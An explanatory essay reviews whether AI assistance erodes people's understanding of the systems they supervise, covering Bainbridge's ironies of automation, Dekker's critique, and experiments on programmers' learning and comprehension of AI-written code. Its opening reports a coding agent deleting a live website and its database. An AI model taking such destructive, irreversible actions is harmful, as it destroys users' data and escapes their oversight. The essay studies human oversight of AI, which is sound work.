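# Does AI assistance reduce people's understanding of the systems they control?

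## What it means to understand a system, and why automation might weaken it

Automation moves people from doing a task to supervising a machine that does it. Pilots programme a computer that steers the aircraft, doctors look at images that software has already marked, and programmers review code that an AI system has written. The person usually stays responsible for the result and may have to take over when something goes wrong. Psychologists and engineers have asked since at least the early 1980s whether people who supervise a system come to understand less of it. The question now extends to AI agents, which carry out multi-step work by taking actions themselves, such as editing files or operating equipment.

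The engineer Alexey Grigorev was updating a website with Anthropic's AI agent Claude Code when the agent began deleting the live site, including a database holding years of course data. According to Fortune (2026), a small setup mistake on a new laptop had left the automation unable to tell the real system from duplicates that were safe to delete. Grigorev had let the agent both prepare and carry out the changes. He restored the data with help from support staff at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, and later wrote that he had "over‑relied on the AI agent".

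To repair damage like this, somebody has to know what was running before, which parts depended on which, and what the agent did to them. The agent may be unable to help because it has incorrect information about the system or is offline. On 29 September, for example, Claude Code sessions failed for much of an hour during an outage, according to Anthropic's log, *Elevated errors on claude.ai, Claude Code, Claude Cowork and the Claude API* (2026). Still, Grigorev's story doesn't show that AI had reduced his understanding. He may have known his servers well but not looked closely at what the agent was about to do.

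*When Code Gets Cheap, Evaluation Gets Scarce* (2026) observes that with earlier autocomplete tools, which suggest the next stretch of code as a programmer types, the developer saw every change as she accepted it. With an agent, the model proposes an action, the surrounding software executes it and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the job is done. The agent can finish a long chain of changes before the developer reaches the point where she meant to check. The volume of code is also new. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites a programmer whose weekly output rose from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000.

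In July and August 2026, the debugging company Undo surveyed 300 senior engineering leaders at large US and UK firms about their use of AI. The leaders said that 35% of AI-generated code goes live before the team fully understands it (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *AI code causes real world production outages*). Undo sells a remedy for that problem, and managers' impressions don't reliably show what their engineers understand, so the figure shows little more than that the worry is common.

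### Understanding and oversight

Understanding a system means being able to say what it is doing and why, predict what it will do next, and find the cause when it goes wrong. People do this with a mental model, an internal picture of how the system works. This picture is always incomplete. A programmer may know exactly how a website takes payments but only vaguely how its backups run, which does no harm until a backup is needed. People can also predict what a system will do without being able to explain it. A plant operator can learn that a pressure reading settles a minute after a valve opens without knowing why, and so have no idea what has broken when it doesn't settle.

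Human oversight means that a person monitors an automated system and can correct or stop it. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) point out that intervening takes both the understanding to see that the system needs correcting and the controls to correct it. The understanding needed depends on the job. Taking over from a system that has failed requires a grasp of the current situation. Catching errors while the system still appears to work is harder, because the overseer has to recognise a wrong answer as wrong. The most demanding job, according to Gaube and colleagues, is to rely on the system when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong, so that the two together do better than either alone. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) adds two conditions for effective oversight, self-control and the wish to prevent the harm, so an overseer who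 understands everything can still fail, for instance from exhaustion.

The EU's AI Act makes some of this a legal duty for high-risk systems. Its oversight rule, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to supply these systems in a form that lets overseers understand their capacities and limitations, notice anomalies, override their output and stop them safely. The rule also mentions automation bias, which is following a machine's advice, or taking its silence to mean that nothing is wrong, when other available evidence shows otherwise. These provisions concern understanding the AI, and a person can understand the AI well but know little about the systems underneath it, such as the servers where Grigorev's trouble lay.

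### Three different losses

Complaints that automation makes people forget how things work usually run together three losses that have different causes and show up in different tests.

People who learn with AI may never develop some skills. For example, someone who programs with an agent from the first day may never learn to trace a fault through a program. To detect this, researchers teach comparable groups with and without AI, then test everyone without it. Studies of experts would miss the effect because experts learned their trade before AI arrived.

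Deskilling is the loss of an ability that a person once had, usually through lack of practice. Researchers can detect it by measuring unassisted performance, meaning how well someone does the task with the automation off, before the automation is introduced and again months or years later. Comparing the results with those of colleagues who never got the automation makes the evidence much stronger, because performance can also change with workload, staffing or the mix of cases.

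A skilled person may also stop paying attention when it matters. Specialists call such a person "out of the loop", meaning that he has lost track of what an automated system is doing because he is watching it rather than operating it. His skill may be intact, and he might still get full marks on a test with the automation off. To detect this lapse, an experimenter can plant a fault in otherwise normal output and see whether the overseer catches it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend that companies routinely test people who supervise AI agents this way, and the paper treats a missed fault as direct evidence that judgement has degraded. A single missed fault is not enough to show this, because the overseer may not have been looking, may have forgotten what such a fault looks like, or may never have known. Testing him on a similar fault with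 the AI off helps to distinguish inattention from ignorance, but finding out whether he forgot or never learned requires his earlier record.

### Bainbridge's argument

Lisanne Bainbridge, then a psychologist at University College London, made the classic argument for expecting these losses in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She took most of her material from industrial process plants and some from aircraft. The five-page paper reports no new experiment. It is persuasive because each step of the argument follows from the one before.

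She begins with the designer, who may regard the human operator as unreliable and automate as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. These are monitoring the automatic system and, when it goes wrong, taking over or calling somebody more experienced.

Taking over from automation requires manual skill to steady the process and mental skill to work out what has failed. An experienced operator can change a plant's output smoothly with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. Physical skills decay without use, especially the sense of how much to adjust and when, so an expert who has spent years watching the plant run may control it like a novice. He then won't be able to tell whether odd readings come from the original fault or from his own clumsy corrections. He also takes over only when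 something is already wrong, which is when the job requires more skill than usual.

Knowledge of the process also depends on use. An operator who meets an unfamiliar problem has to work out a response from what he knows about the process. Bainbridge argued that people develop such knowledge only through use and feedback, and retrieve it easily only if they use it often. They retain little from classroom teaching without practice. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day worked because they were "riding on" the skills of the former manual operators who supervised them, and that later generations of operators would not have those skills. In the terms above, deskilling in the first generation would lead to failed skill formation in the next.

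The operator also needs to know what the plant is doing. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for the plant. Somebody who has to take over in seconds has no time to do this.

Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. Operators can rely on alarms instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. A deeper difficulty with monitoring is that the operator cannot check the computer's decisions one by one as they happen, because the company installed it to make them faster and better than he can. He can judge only whether the results look acceptable.

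Bainbridge argued that as automation improves, operators intervene less often, get less practice, and face harder cases when they do intervene. Her best-known conclusion is that the most successful automated systems may therefore need the most spending on training.

The conclusion that automation weakens understanding holds only if the system still fails occasionally, a person is still the fallback, and people learn how the system works mainly through ordinary operation. Bainbridge acknowledged that operators get plenty of experience where alarms sound all day. By her reasoning, a programmer whose coding agent constantly needs help would stay more skilled than one whose agent almost never does.

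Strauch (2017), in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*, counted 1,800 scholarly works that had cited Bainbridge's paper by November 2016, against 564 for an influential 1980 paper on cockpit automation. He attributed part of its success to timing. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had prompted calls to remove human operators from such systems, and Bainbridge explained why that would not remove human error. Strauch, formerly of the US accident investigation agency, also compared her predictions with later accidents. On one cruise ship, the captain and his deputy entered the wrong sea conditions into an automated navigation system, loosened its steering limit to silence the alarms, and left the bridge. The second mate, who didn't know about those settings, saw turns he couldn't explain. He switched to manual steering and made the turns steadily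 worse until the ship heeled 24 degrees, injuring 298 of the 4,454 people aboard.

That is close to the oscillation Bainbridge described, but it supports only part of her argument. The mate did not know the ship's current state, but nothing in Strauch's account shows that the mate's steering had deteriorated from disuse, and the investigators cited inadequate training in the navigation system. Strauch was also looking for accidents that fit her argument, and there are no reports of the accidents that automation prevented to compare them with.

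Software engineers have recently taken up the argument. Great Circle (2026) argues that when AI tools help run online services, engineers first lose track of what their systems are doing and then lose their skill at structured debugging, while the problems that still reach them become harder and rarer. InfoQ (2026) describes the same pattern in incident response, the work of restoring a broken service, and calls it the Leftover Principle. Mitchell and colleagues summarize it as "oversight degrades the overseer". These arguments extend Bainbridge's reasoning to a new setting. Many practitioners find them plausible, but that is not an independent test of them.

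### Cognitive offloading

Bainbridge said that people lose what they do not use, and psychologists have since described why people stop using it. In *Cognitive Offloading*, Risko and Gilbert (2016) define offloading as using physical action to change a task's information-processing requirements so that it demands less thought. Examples include tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture and setting a reminder on a phone. *The benefits and potential costs of cognitive offloading for retrospective information*, a review of offloading in memory tasks, gives the everyday example of a shopping list.

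Automation may weaken understanding by removing the effort that builds it. Bainbridge drew on memory research suggesting that people remember information better the more they have processed it for meaning, and she wondered whether operators would learn less about a plant from a display so clear that they need not think about it. Asking an AI agent to find a bug removes more of this effort than any display does, because the programmer skips the search in which she would have formed guesses about the program, seen some of them fail and corrected her mental model.

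The kind of work a person hands over therefore matters more than the amount. A programmer who lets an AI fill in repetitive formatting misses practice that would have taught her almost nothing, but if she lets it trace causes, she misses the practice that builds that skill. People don't always judge this difference well. According to the highlights of Risko and Gilbert's review, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Using the Outside World to Save on Brainpower*, people decide to offload partly because of beliefs about their own abilities, and those beliefs can be wrong. Someone who thinks she follows the AI's work may see no reason to do any of it herself.

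Offloading explains fairly well why people never develop some skills and lose others, but automation bias and the limits of vigilance better explain why an expert misses an obvious alarm.

### Reasons to expect the opposite

Automation also frees attention, which people may use to understand the system. Bainbridge cites some early evidence for this in her own paper. In an experiment by Johannsen and Rouse, pilots on autopilot reported planning less deeply when conditions outside were abnormal, but planning more when the aircraft itself had an emergency. The experimenters suggested that the autopilot had freed the pilots from steering and given them time to think. In work by Ephrath and Young, people controlled a single simple process better by hand, but in a busy cockpit simulator the autopilot improved overall control. Automation seems to help most when people would otherwise have too much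 to do.

On this view, programmers with AI should know less about individual lines and more about how the parts of a program fit together. Whether they do depends largely on how they spend the time AI saves them. Managers in Undo's survey estimated that their engineers spend 16.9 hours a week debugging and 9.8 producing code. If these estimates are right, AI has given the engineers a lot of practice at finding faults, which Bainbridge expected automation to take away. But 93% of the managers said that an AI hallucination, a false claim presented as fact, had led to a wrong diagnosis of a problem's root cause, so AI evidently does some of the fault-finding too.

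A second argument for optimism is that AI can teach. Unlike the control systems of 1983, a language model can answer an operator's questions. It can explain an unfamiliar program at whatever level she asks for, set her problems, and correct her predictions. This would provide the use and feedback that Bainbridge thought knowledge needs, without requiring her to operate the system by hand. Mitchell and colleagues reply that users rarely engage deeply with explanations, and that explanations can be wrong and can raise trust where it is undeserved. Both sides can be right about different users. Those who work through problems with an AI tutor get practice with feedback, while reading an explanation is closer to the classroom lessons that Bainbridge expected operators to forget.

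Finally, losing some skills may not matter. A speaker in an InfoQ talk on Bainbridge remarked that few programmers now write assembly, the low-level language into which compilers translate their code. Mitchell and colleagues consider a related objection, that people will adjust to agents as they adjusted to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise. This shows that supervising agents is harder, but not that people will fail to learn how. Whether a fading skill matters depends largely on what happens when the automation stops. It matters more for a pilot in the air than for a programmer, who can often wait out an hour's outage. Bainbridge accepted that a process which is simple and cheap to shut down should shut itself down.

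### Dekker's critique

Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher at Griffith University in Australia, has objected for two decades to the way his field describes these problems. In *Human factors and folk models*, Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) criticized "complacency", the usual term for trusting automation too much to monitor it. They argued that the term relabels the failure without breaking it down into anything measurable, that no observation could prove it wrong, and that people apply it to situations it was never meant to cover. *The danger of losing situation awareness* repeats John Flach's warning about the resulting circular reasoning, in which an operator loses awareness of the situation because he was complacent, and the loss of awareness is the evidence that he was complacent. Defenders answer that a large body of experiments has given several of these concepts measurable definitions.

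*The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) extends the critique beyond vocabulary. It says that the discipline treats people as unreliable components whose variability needs controlling, when that variability keeps imperfect systems running. It describes anaesthetic teams whose new patient monitor suited their work badly. They devised an elaborate routine for reconfiguring it before every operation so that they could follow rapid changes in blood pressure. People in that position are learning how their equipment behaves, and a theory that predicts only decline leaves out this learning.

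Hollnagel and Dekker also discuss the two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in which automatic software pushed the nose down. Boeing had insisted that pilots switching from earlier 737 models needed no extra training, and it had not told them that the software existed before the first crash. Any gaps in those pilots' understanding of the system came from missing training and information, not from disuse or inattention. Researchers who attribute poor understanding to automation have to rule out this simpler cause.

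This raises the standard of proof but doesn't refute Bainbridge, whose main claims concern practice and performance. In 2004, Dekker and Hollnagel advised measuring what people do and putting less weight on inferred states of mind. The tests described above meet that standard because they measure performance after learning, unassisted performance over time, and the detection of planted faults.

### What each side should expect to find

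If Bainbridge is right, people who learn with AI should do worse once it is turned off than people who learned without it, especially at finding faults and predicting how the system will behave. Experienced people should get worse at working unassisted after automation is introduced, and should decline more than colleagues who don't use it. People overseeing automation should miss planted faults that they catch when working alone. A more distinctive prediction is that these losses should be worst where the automation fails least often. Regular manual practice should also reduce them.

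If the optimists are right, people with AI should match or beat people without it at diagnosis and prediction, even if they remember less detail. Those who use AI to question and test themselves should do better than people without it. Unassisted performance should fall only in tasks that nobody has to do by hand any more, and people should handle rare emergencies at least as well as before.

Some results will fit both accounts. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* summarises an experiment by Balepur and colleagues in which coding agents helped people complete a first task but lowered their comprehension of the code. When these people extended the program without the agent, they lost most of their head start. The drop in comprehension favours Bainbridge's account. But people can lose a head start without falling behind, so an optimist could fairly ask whether the agent users did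 any worse on the second task than those who had written everything themselves.

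## Experiments on what people learn and remember when AI helps them

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports an experiment on programmers that tests Bainbridge's prediction about people who learn with AI. Tamkin works at Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools, and Shen did the research on a fellowship there, so the company had little commercial reason to want their result.

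### Learning an unfamiliar library

Shen and Tamkin recruited 52 programmers who wrote Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) for programs that run several jobs at once. After a short warm-up without AI, the programmers had at most 35 minutes to write a timer that prints every passing second while other functions run, and a function that fetches records and handles missing ones. A random half of the programmers had a chat assistant running OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had access to their code and would write a complete, correct solution if asked. Both groups had written instructions and web search.

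Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI. For debugging questions, programmers had to find and diagnose the fault in a piece of code. For code-reading questions, they had to work out what a program does, such as when each of its jobs starts and finishes. Conceptual questions covered the principles behind Trio, such as what happens to a parent task when one of its child tasks fails. Together, these questions come close to testing understanding in the sense used here. The researchers left out code-writing questions because syntax mistakes are easy to fix with a web search or an AI query.

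The AI group averaged 50% and the group without AI 67%, according to Anthropic's summary of the study. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur in about one in a hundred such experiments (p = 0.010). The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.391). Four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI completed it.

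Both the paper and the summary describe the AI group's score as 17% lower, but the difference is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the other group's 67%. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, which is about 15 percentage points and still about a quarter of the other group's score.

To compare results across experiments with different tests, researchers often use Cohen's d, which expresses a gap between two groups in units of the spread of individual scores:

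d = (average without AI − average with AI) ÷ standard deviation

The gap between the groups' average scores was about three quarters of a standard deviation (d = 0.738). The standard deviation measures how far individuals typically fall from their group's average. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen programmer from the group without AI would outscore one from the AI group about 70% of the time. But with only 52 people the estimate is imprecise, and by the standard formula the true d could plausibly be from about 0.2 to 1.3. The experiment is fairly good evidence that the AI group learned less, but much weaker evidence of the size of the difference.

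In Shen and Tamkin's first two pilot studies, 35% and then 25% of participants used AI where the rules forbade it, which tends to hide a real difference between groups. The researchers then moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings, so there is some reason to trust that the control group in the main study followed the rules.

The gap was widest on debugging questions and narrowest on code reading. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the control group ran into more errors and had to resolve them alone. The median programmer without AI hit three errors, against one for the AI group. Some were typos, but others came from misusing Trio, such as forgetting to make the program wait for a job. Fixing an error of that kind requires a concept that the quiz later tested. This explanation fits Bainbridge's claim that people build knowledge through use and feedback. However,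 the researchers didn't preregister the breakdown by question type, and they didn't vary how many errors people met. Researchers could test the explanation by giving AI users code with planted faults to repair and checking whether their debugging scores improve.

The AI users seem to have noticed that they were learning less. They rated their own learning lower than the control group rated theirs, and one wrote afterwards, "By using the AI assistant, I feel like I got lazy."

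### Six ways of using the assistant

The AI users averaged 50%, but their scores varied widely. The researchers watched the recordings and sorted 24 of the 26 AI users into six groups, based on what they asked the assistant and how much they did themselves.

| Pattern | What the programmers did | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI delegation | Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
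| Progressive AI reliance | Began with a question or two, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Iterative AI debugging | Repeatedly asked the AI to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Conceptual inquiry | Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Hybrid code-explanation | Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Generation-then-comprehension | Had the AI write code, then questioned it until they understood | 2 | 24 | 86% |

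Asking the AI many questions did not guarantee learning. People who used it repeatedly to debug sent 5 to 15 queries each, took the longest and scored the worst. People who retyped the AI's code by hand did about as well on the quiz as people who pasted it. The seven who asked only about concepts hit many errors, resolved them without help, and scored about the same as the control group, who had no AI. Scores were clearly higher than the control group's for only one pattern of AI use, which two people followed.

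Shen and Tamkin decided at random who got the assistant, but the programmers chose how to use it, so the experiment can't show that delegating lowers a programmer's score by 25 or 30 points or that asking for explanations prevents the loss. Someone who already half understood this kind of programming could ask only about concepts, while someone who was lost might paste in one error message after another. Their scores would differ even if how they used the AI had no effect on what they learned. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) likewise treats the average effect of AI as causal and the contrast between patterns of use as descriptive, and Anthropic's summary also disclaims any causal link. The groups are also tiny, and in a group of two, replacing one strong programmer with a weak one could erase the result.

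Better evidence comes from experiments that randomly assign people to use the same AI tool in different ways, for instance by having it withhold answers or by requiring learners to take notes. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found six such experiments. In four, steering people to work with the AI instead of having it do the work raised later test scores by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. The other two found no gain. So how people use AI probably affects what they learn, but the table is a poor guide to how much.

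### What students remember two days later

Shen and Tamkin tested people within minutes of the task. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), Bergh, Vassar and colleagues at the University of New South Wales tested memory again after 48 hours. They analysed results from 55 computer science students, nearly all with a year or less of experience programming in C. The students had 30 minutes to solve three short C problems. One group used ChatGPT-4.5 and the other used Google with its AI features turned off.

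The ChatGPT group wrote better code, scoring 89% against the Google group's 69%. All the students then answered ten open questions about the work, some on general concepts and some on details of their own solutions. Three markers scored the answers without knowing who had used AI. The ChatGPT group got 41% and the Google group 53%. When the students answered the same questions two days later, the groups got 39% and 52%. The differences on the two rounds of questions are 0.71 and 0.77 standard deviations (Hedges' g, which is Cohen's d corrected for small samples), close to what Shen and Tamkin found.

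Both groups lost only a point or two, so there is no sign that the AI users forgot faster. They had learned less to begin with. Both groups may have forgotten so little because answering the questions the first time was practice for the second, and because students knew a follow-up was coming.

When asked immediately after the task to recall a line of code they had submitted, 85% of the Google group could do so accurately, against 48% of the ChatGPT group. After two days, 41% of the ChatGPT group couldn't recall any line, even partly, compared with 4% of the Google group. The ChatGPT group regarded 45% of the code they submitted as their own, while the Google group regarded 81% as theirs. The recall results are better evidence of whether students had engaged with the code at all than of whether they understood it, because a good engineer may forget the lines of a program but remember its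 design.

The ChatGPT group also spent less time on the work, 16 minutes on average compared with 24. Three of its members finished the hardest problem in under a minute. The Google group may have remembered more because they thought harder, or simply because they looked at the problems for longer. Bergh and Vassar chose not to adjust for time because they considered finishing early part of ChatGPT's effect. That is a reasonable way to estimate the total effect, but it doesn't show what caused it. Time is a weaker explanation for Shen and Tamkin's result, since their two groups took about equally long.

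One student did try to use ChatGPT as a tutor, asking it for hints and next steps. The exchange was repetitive and unproductive, ChatGPT gave contradictory answers, and the student ran out of time on the second problem.

### Giving up after the AI is gone

People who have to take over from AI need persistence as well as knowledge, because the first idea they try rarely fixes a fault. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) report three randomised experiments with 1,222 American adults recruited online. In the first, people worked through 12 fraction problems, some with a sidebar where OpenAI's GPT-5 could give them the answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems to do alone. People could skip any problem, and the researchers treated skipping as a sign of giving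 up.

On those last three problems, people who had used AI solved 57% and skipped 20%, while people who had worked alone throughout solved 74% and skipped 11%. But the comparison was seriously flawed because the researchers excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and AI users could solve that many by copying answers. This excluded 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it, which probably left more people who were bad at fractions in the AI group.

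Liu and colleagues saw the problem and ran a second, larger experiment, screening people on three easy problems before anyone had AI. They also gave the control group a sidebar of worked examples and removed it when the other group lost AI, so that both groups lost some help. The gap shrank, with AI users solving 71% of problems and the control group 77% (d = 0.20). AI users still skipped slightly more often, 10% against 7%, but this could easily be chance (p = 0.239). The third experiment used reading-comprehension questions and found larger differences. AI users solved 76% against the control group's 89%, and skipped 8% against 1%.

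The evidence that people solve fewer problems just after losing access to AI is therefore fairly good, but the evidence that they give up more often, which the paper's title mentions first, is less consistent. Only the reading experiment shows this clearly without the faulty filter.

These adults learned fractions at school, and ten minutes with a chatbot can't have made them forget. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so working alone feels harder than before. Alternatively, the control group may have done better because it had just practiced on a dozen problems by hand. The experiments don't show which explanation is right, and nobody knows whether the effect outlasts the session. Participants were also paid the same whether or not their answers were correct, so they had less reason to keep going than an engineer with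 a broken payment system.

The second experiment also shows why comparing people by how they chose to use AI is misleading. People who said they had mainly asked GPT-5 for answers solved 65% of the final problems, and people who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group. The 37 people who said they had ignored the assistant solved 89%, which was 12 points more than the control group, although both groups had practiced in much the same way. The AI can't have taught these 37 people anything, so they were probably more able or more motivated from the start, even though the easy screening problems had not shown it. Such differences may also explain some of the gap between people who asked for hints and people who asked for answers.

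### When AI helps people learn

Other experiments have found the opposite. Contractor and Reyes gave 211 students at Middlebury College in Vermont up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Half could use AI. On a test without AI straight afterwards, those students scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the rest, who averaged 56.3%. A week later their lead was 3.9 points, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.068). No one broke the rules on the second test, but the students allowed AI broke them more often than the rest on the first, and the researchers estimate that this accounts for about a fifth of their lead on that test.

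Most of the students used GPT-4o, the same model that Shen and Tamkin's programmers had, rather than a special tutoring system. One difference may be the participants' incentives. Contractor and Reyes gave students a lottery ticket for every correct test answer, which rewarded learning. Shen and Tamkin paid a flat $150 and encouraged people to finish quickly. Bergh and Vassar's students and Liu's participants also earned nothing extra for doing well. People may be more likely to ask AI for explanations, rather than answers, when they have a reason to learn and not just to finish. This idea is untested, and the tasks also differ. Reading about gene editing calls for explanations, which chatbots supply readily, while debugging takes practice.

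The Middlebury students' use of AI fits this account. Of those who used it, 61% worked with it, mostly to have concepts explained, and 9% had it do the work for them. The students who had AI do the work handed in much better essays than the control group in the first session, but they had lost that advantage a week later, when everyone wrote without AI. These students also chose how to use AI, so the earlier caution applies.

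Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning*, pooled ten programming studies with 1,069 learners in total, all from before Shen and Tamkin's paper. Overall, AI had no statistically significant effect on exam results (g = 0.14). Students who could use AI during the exam did much better than students without AI (g = 0.76), but when they couldn't use it, the difference was about zero (g = −0.06, with a plausible range from −0.36 to 0.24).

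That range is consistent with a modest average loss, but not with one as large as Shen and Tamkin's. However, most of the studies took place in school or university courses lasting weeks, where students have teachers and exams that push them to learn regardless of the tools they use, which a programmer learning a library at work doesn't have. Six of the ten studies also did not assign students at random. The meta-analysis makes it hard to argue that AI always stunts learning. Like the other experiments, it also supports the narrower point that work done with AI is a bad measure of what the person knows. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found this with logic puzzles too, where people's scores with AI overstated how well they did alone soon afterwards.

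### From newcomers to experienced staff with agents

None of these experiments measured deskilling. They tested people on new material, or minutes after taking a tool away, and the longest follow-up was about a week. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reviews several of them and also concludes that they do not by themselves show lasting skill loss. Bergh and Vassar's first-year students had no long-practiced skill to lose, unlike an engineer who has diagnosed server failures for fifteen years.

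But experienced people also often work with things that are new to them. More than half of Shen and Tamkin's participants had been coding for at least seven years, although Anthropic's summary calls them mostly junior. They knew how to program but were new to the Trio library, and the group without AI scored higher at every level of experience. A senior engineer is in much the same position when her agent has just built part of a service on a library she has never used. The experiment gives some reason to think that she will learn less about that part than if she had built it herself, and that she will notice the difference when she tries to find faults in it.

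Experience may also affect what people learn from using AI. According to Contractor and Reyes, Autor and colleagues found that an AI drafting assistant improved the later unassisted work of senior patent lawyers, but not of junior ones. Perhaps the senior lawyers knew enough to judge the drafts and learn from the good ones. Autor's public registration of the trial, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, describes a plan to train the lawyers to use the tool as well as give them access to it, so the result may not hold for professionals whose employers give them an AI agent without training.

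Shen and Tamkin argue that people should hand over at least as much thinking to a coding agent as to the chat assistant in their study, because agents need even less from the user. This is plausible, since only 16 of the 25 AI users whose recordings they had asked the assistant to generate code, whereas a coding agent writes code by default. If everyone with an agent learned as little as the four programmers who delegated everything, the average score would drop from 50% to about 39%. But four people who chose to work that way are weak evidence for such a forecast, and some users would spend the time an agent saves asking it questions. A more capable model would probably not have changed the original result much, since GPT-4o could already solve both tasks outright.

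Direct evidence on agents is only starting to appear. Besides the experiment by Balepur and colleagues, *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), there is *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), an observational study of experienced developers working with a coding agent in March 2026. But it covered only ten developers, all on one codebase, and according to the paper, the tools have already changed since then.

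## Experiments on how well programmers understand code that AI wrote for them

Shen and Tamkin tested knowledge of the library, but a programmer can know a library well without knowing what her own program does with it. To repair the program, she also needs to know things like which function redraws the page, why one check comes before another, and what breaks if she renames something. Programmers used to learn most of this by writing the code, so researchers had little reason to test it. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) looked through a survey of 95 earlier experiments on code comprehension and found none that tested people on code they had produced themselves, although computing teachers had tried it with students.

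### How to test understanding of one's own program

Recall questions test whether a programmer remembers what her code contains, such as which of several function names appear in it. They are easy to mark, but she can forget a name and still know how her program works. For a question about purpose, researchers show her a piece of her code and ask what it is for. They can also ask what the program would do if that piece were different, for instance if a loop stopped one row early. In a fault-finding test, she looks for errors that the experimenter has planted in a working program. In an extension test, she adds a feature to the program.

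Understanding a program means being able to explain its purpose, predict the effects of changing it and diagnose its faults. Extending a program draws on all three abilities, but it is also easier when the original code is tidy and works, whether or not the programmer understands it.

Every participant writes a different program, so researchers have to build each test on the spot. Balepur and colleagues had a language model fill in question templates from each person's code, while Oertel's team edited faults into each program by hand. Neither team told participants about the test beforehand, because people who expect a test may study the code more than usual. Shen and Tamkin's programmers did know that a quiz would follow, according to Anthropic.

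### An agent compared with a limited chatbot

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, 54 computer science students at two US colleges had up to 50 minutes to build a web version of tic-tac-toe with a five-by-five board and modified rules. Half the students had an agent that edited their files and summarised what it had done. The others had a chatbot that couldn't see their code and would supply only generic snippets a few lines long, so they had to write the program themselves. Both tools used OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

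The comparison group therefore had AI too. Balepur and colleagues chose this design partly because people in no-AI groups often use AI anyway. The experiment shows what students lose when AI writes the program instead of answering questions about syntax, but not what they would lose compared with working without AI.

The agent users met more of the game's requirements and finished sooner than the chatbot users. With the chatbot, students who had done well on a background quiz produced better programs than those who had done badly, but with the agent the two groups' programs were equally accurate.

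Everyone then answered twelve questions, three of each type, without access to their code apart from the snippets in the questions.

| What the questions asked | Agent users | Chatbot users | Gap (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of these names and elements are in your code? | 70% | 79% | 0.59 |
| Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% | 1.87 |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% | 0.83 |
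| What would happen if this code changed? | 74% | 75% | 0.03 |

The agent users averaged about 67% across the four types, and the chatbot users averaged 84%. The gaps on the code's purpose and on recognising one's own code are both large by the usual convention.

Guessing would get half of the two-snippet questions right, so the agent users could barely recognise their own code. This gap is the biggest, but the gap in knowing what functions are for probably matters more, because a programmer who doesn't know a function's purpose will struggle to decide whether it is behaving correctly. People remember what they typed, and an engineer can maintain a program without knowing which of two equivalent wordings it contains.

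The agent users did about as well as the chatbot users at predicting the effect of a change. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that people who work with an agent still learn how the website behaves but not how the code produces that behaviour. The scores don't fit the first explanation well, because chatbot users did worse on these questions than on any other type. The second is plausible, because the students could watch the game running as they worked on it. But with only three questions per person, the result is imprecise. The standard errors in the paper imply that agent users could be anywhere from about 18 percentage points worse to 16 points better, so the study may have missed a moderate loss.

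The agent users also had more code to keep track of, mostly because their games did more. They averaged 125 lines of JavaScript, compared with 83 for the chatbot users. The chatbot users might also have received easier questions because their games were less complete. To check for this, the researchers controlled for how accurate each person's game was, and the gap in comprehension remained.

### Extending the game

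The students then had 20 minutes to add a new way to win, colour the symbols and build a reset button. Everyone used the limited chatbot. Only 16% said they had expected a second task.

The agent users did no worse at this than the people who had written their own code. Their extensions scored about 4 percentage points higher, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.71). Balepur and colleagues split this difference into parts using a path model, which estimates how much of an effect passes through each of several intermediate steps:

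total difference (+3.8 points) = better starting program (+17.7) − weaker comprehension (20.4) + everything else (+6.5)

On this estimate, the agent gave its users a better program to build on, but they understood it less well, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. That would explain how a team can lose understanding for some time without a drop in output.

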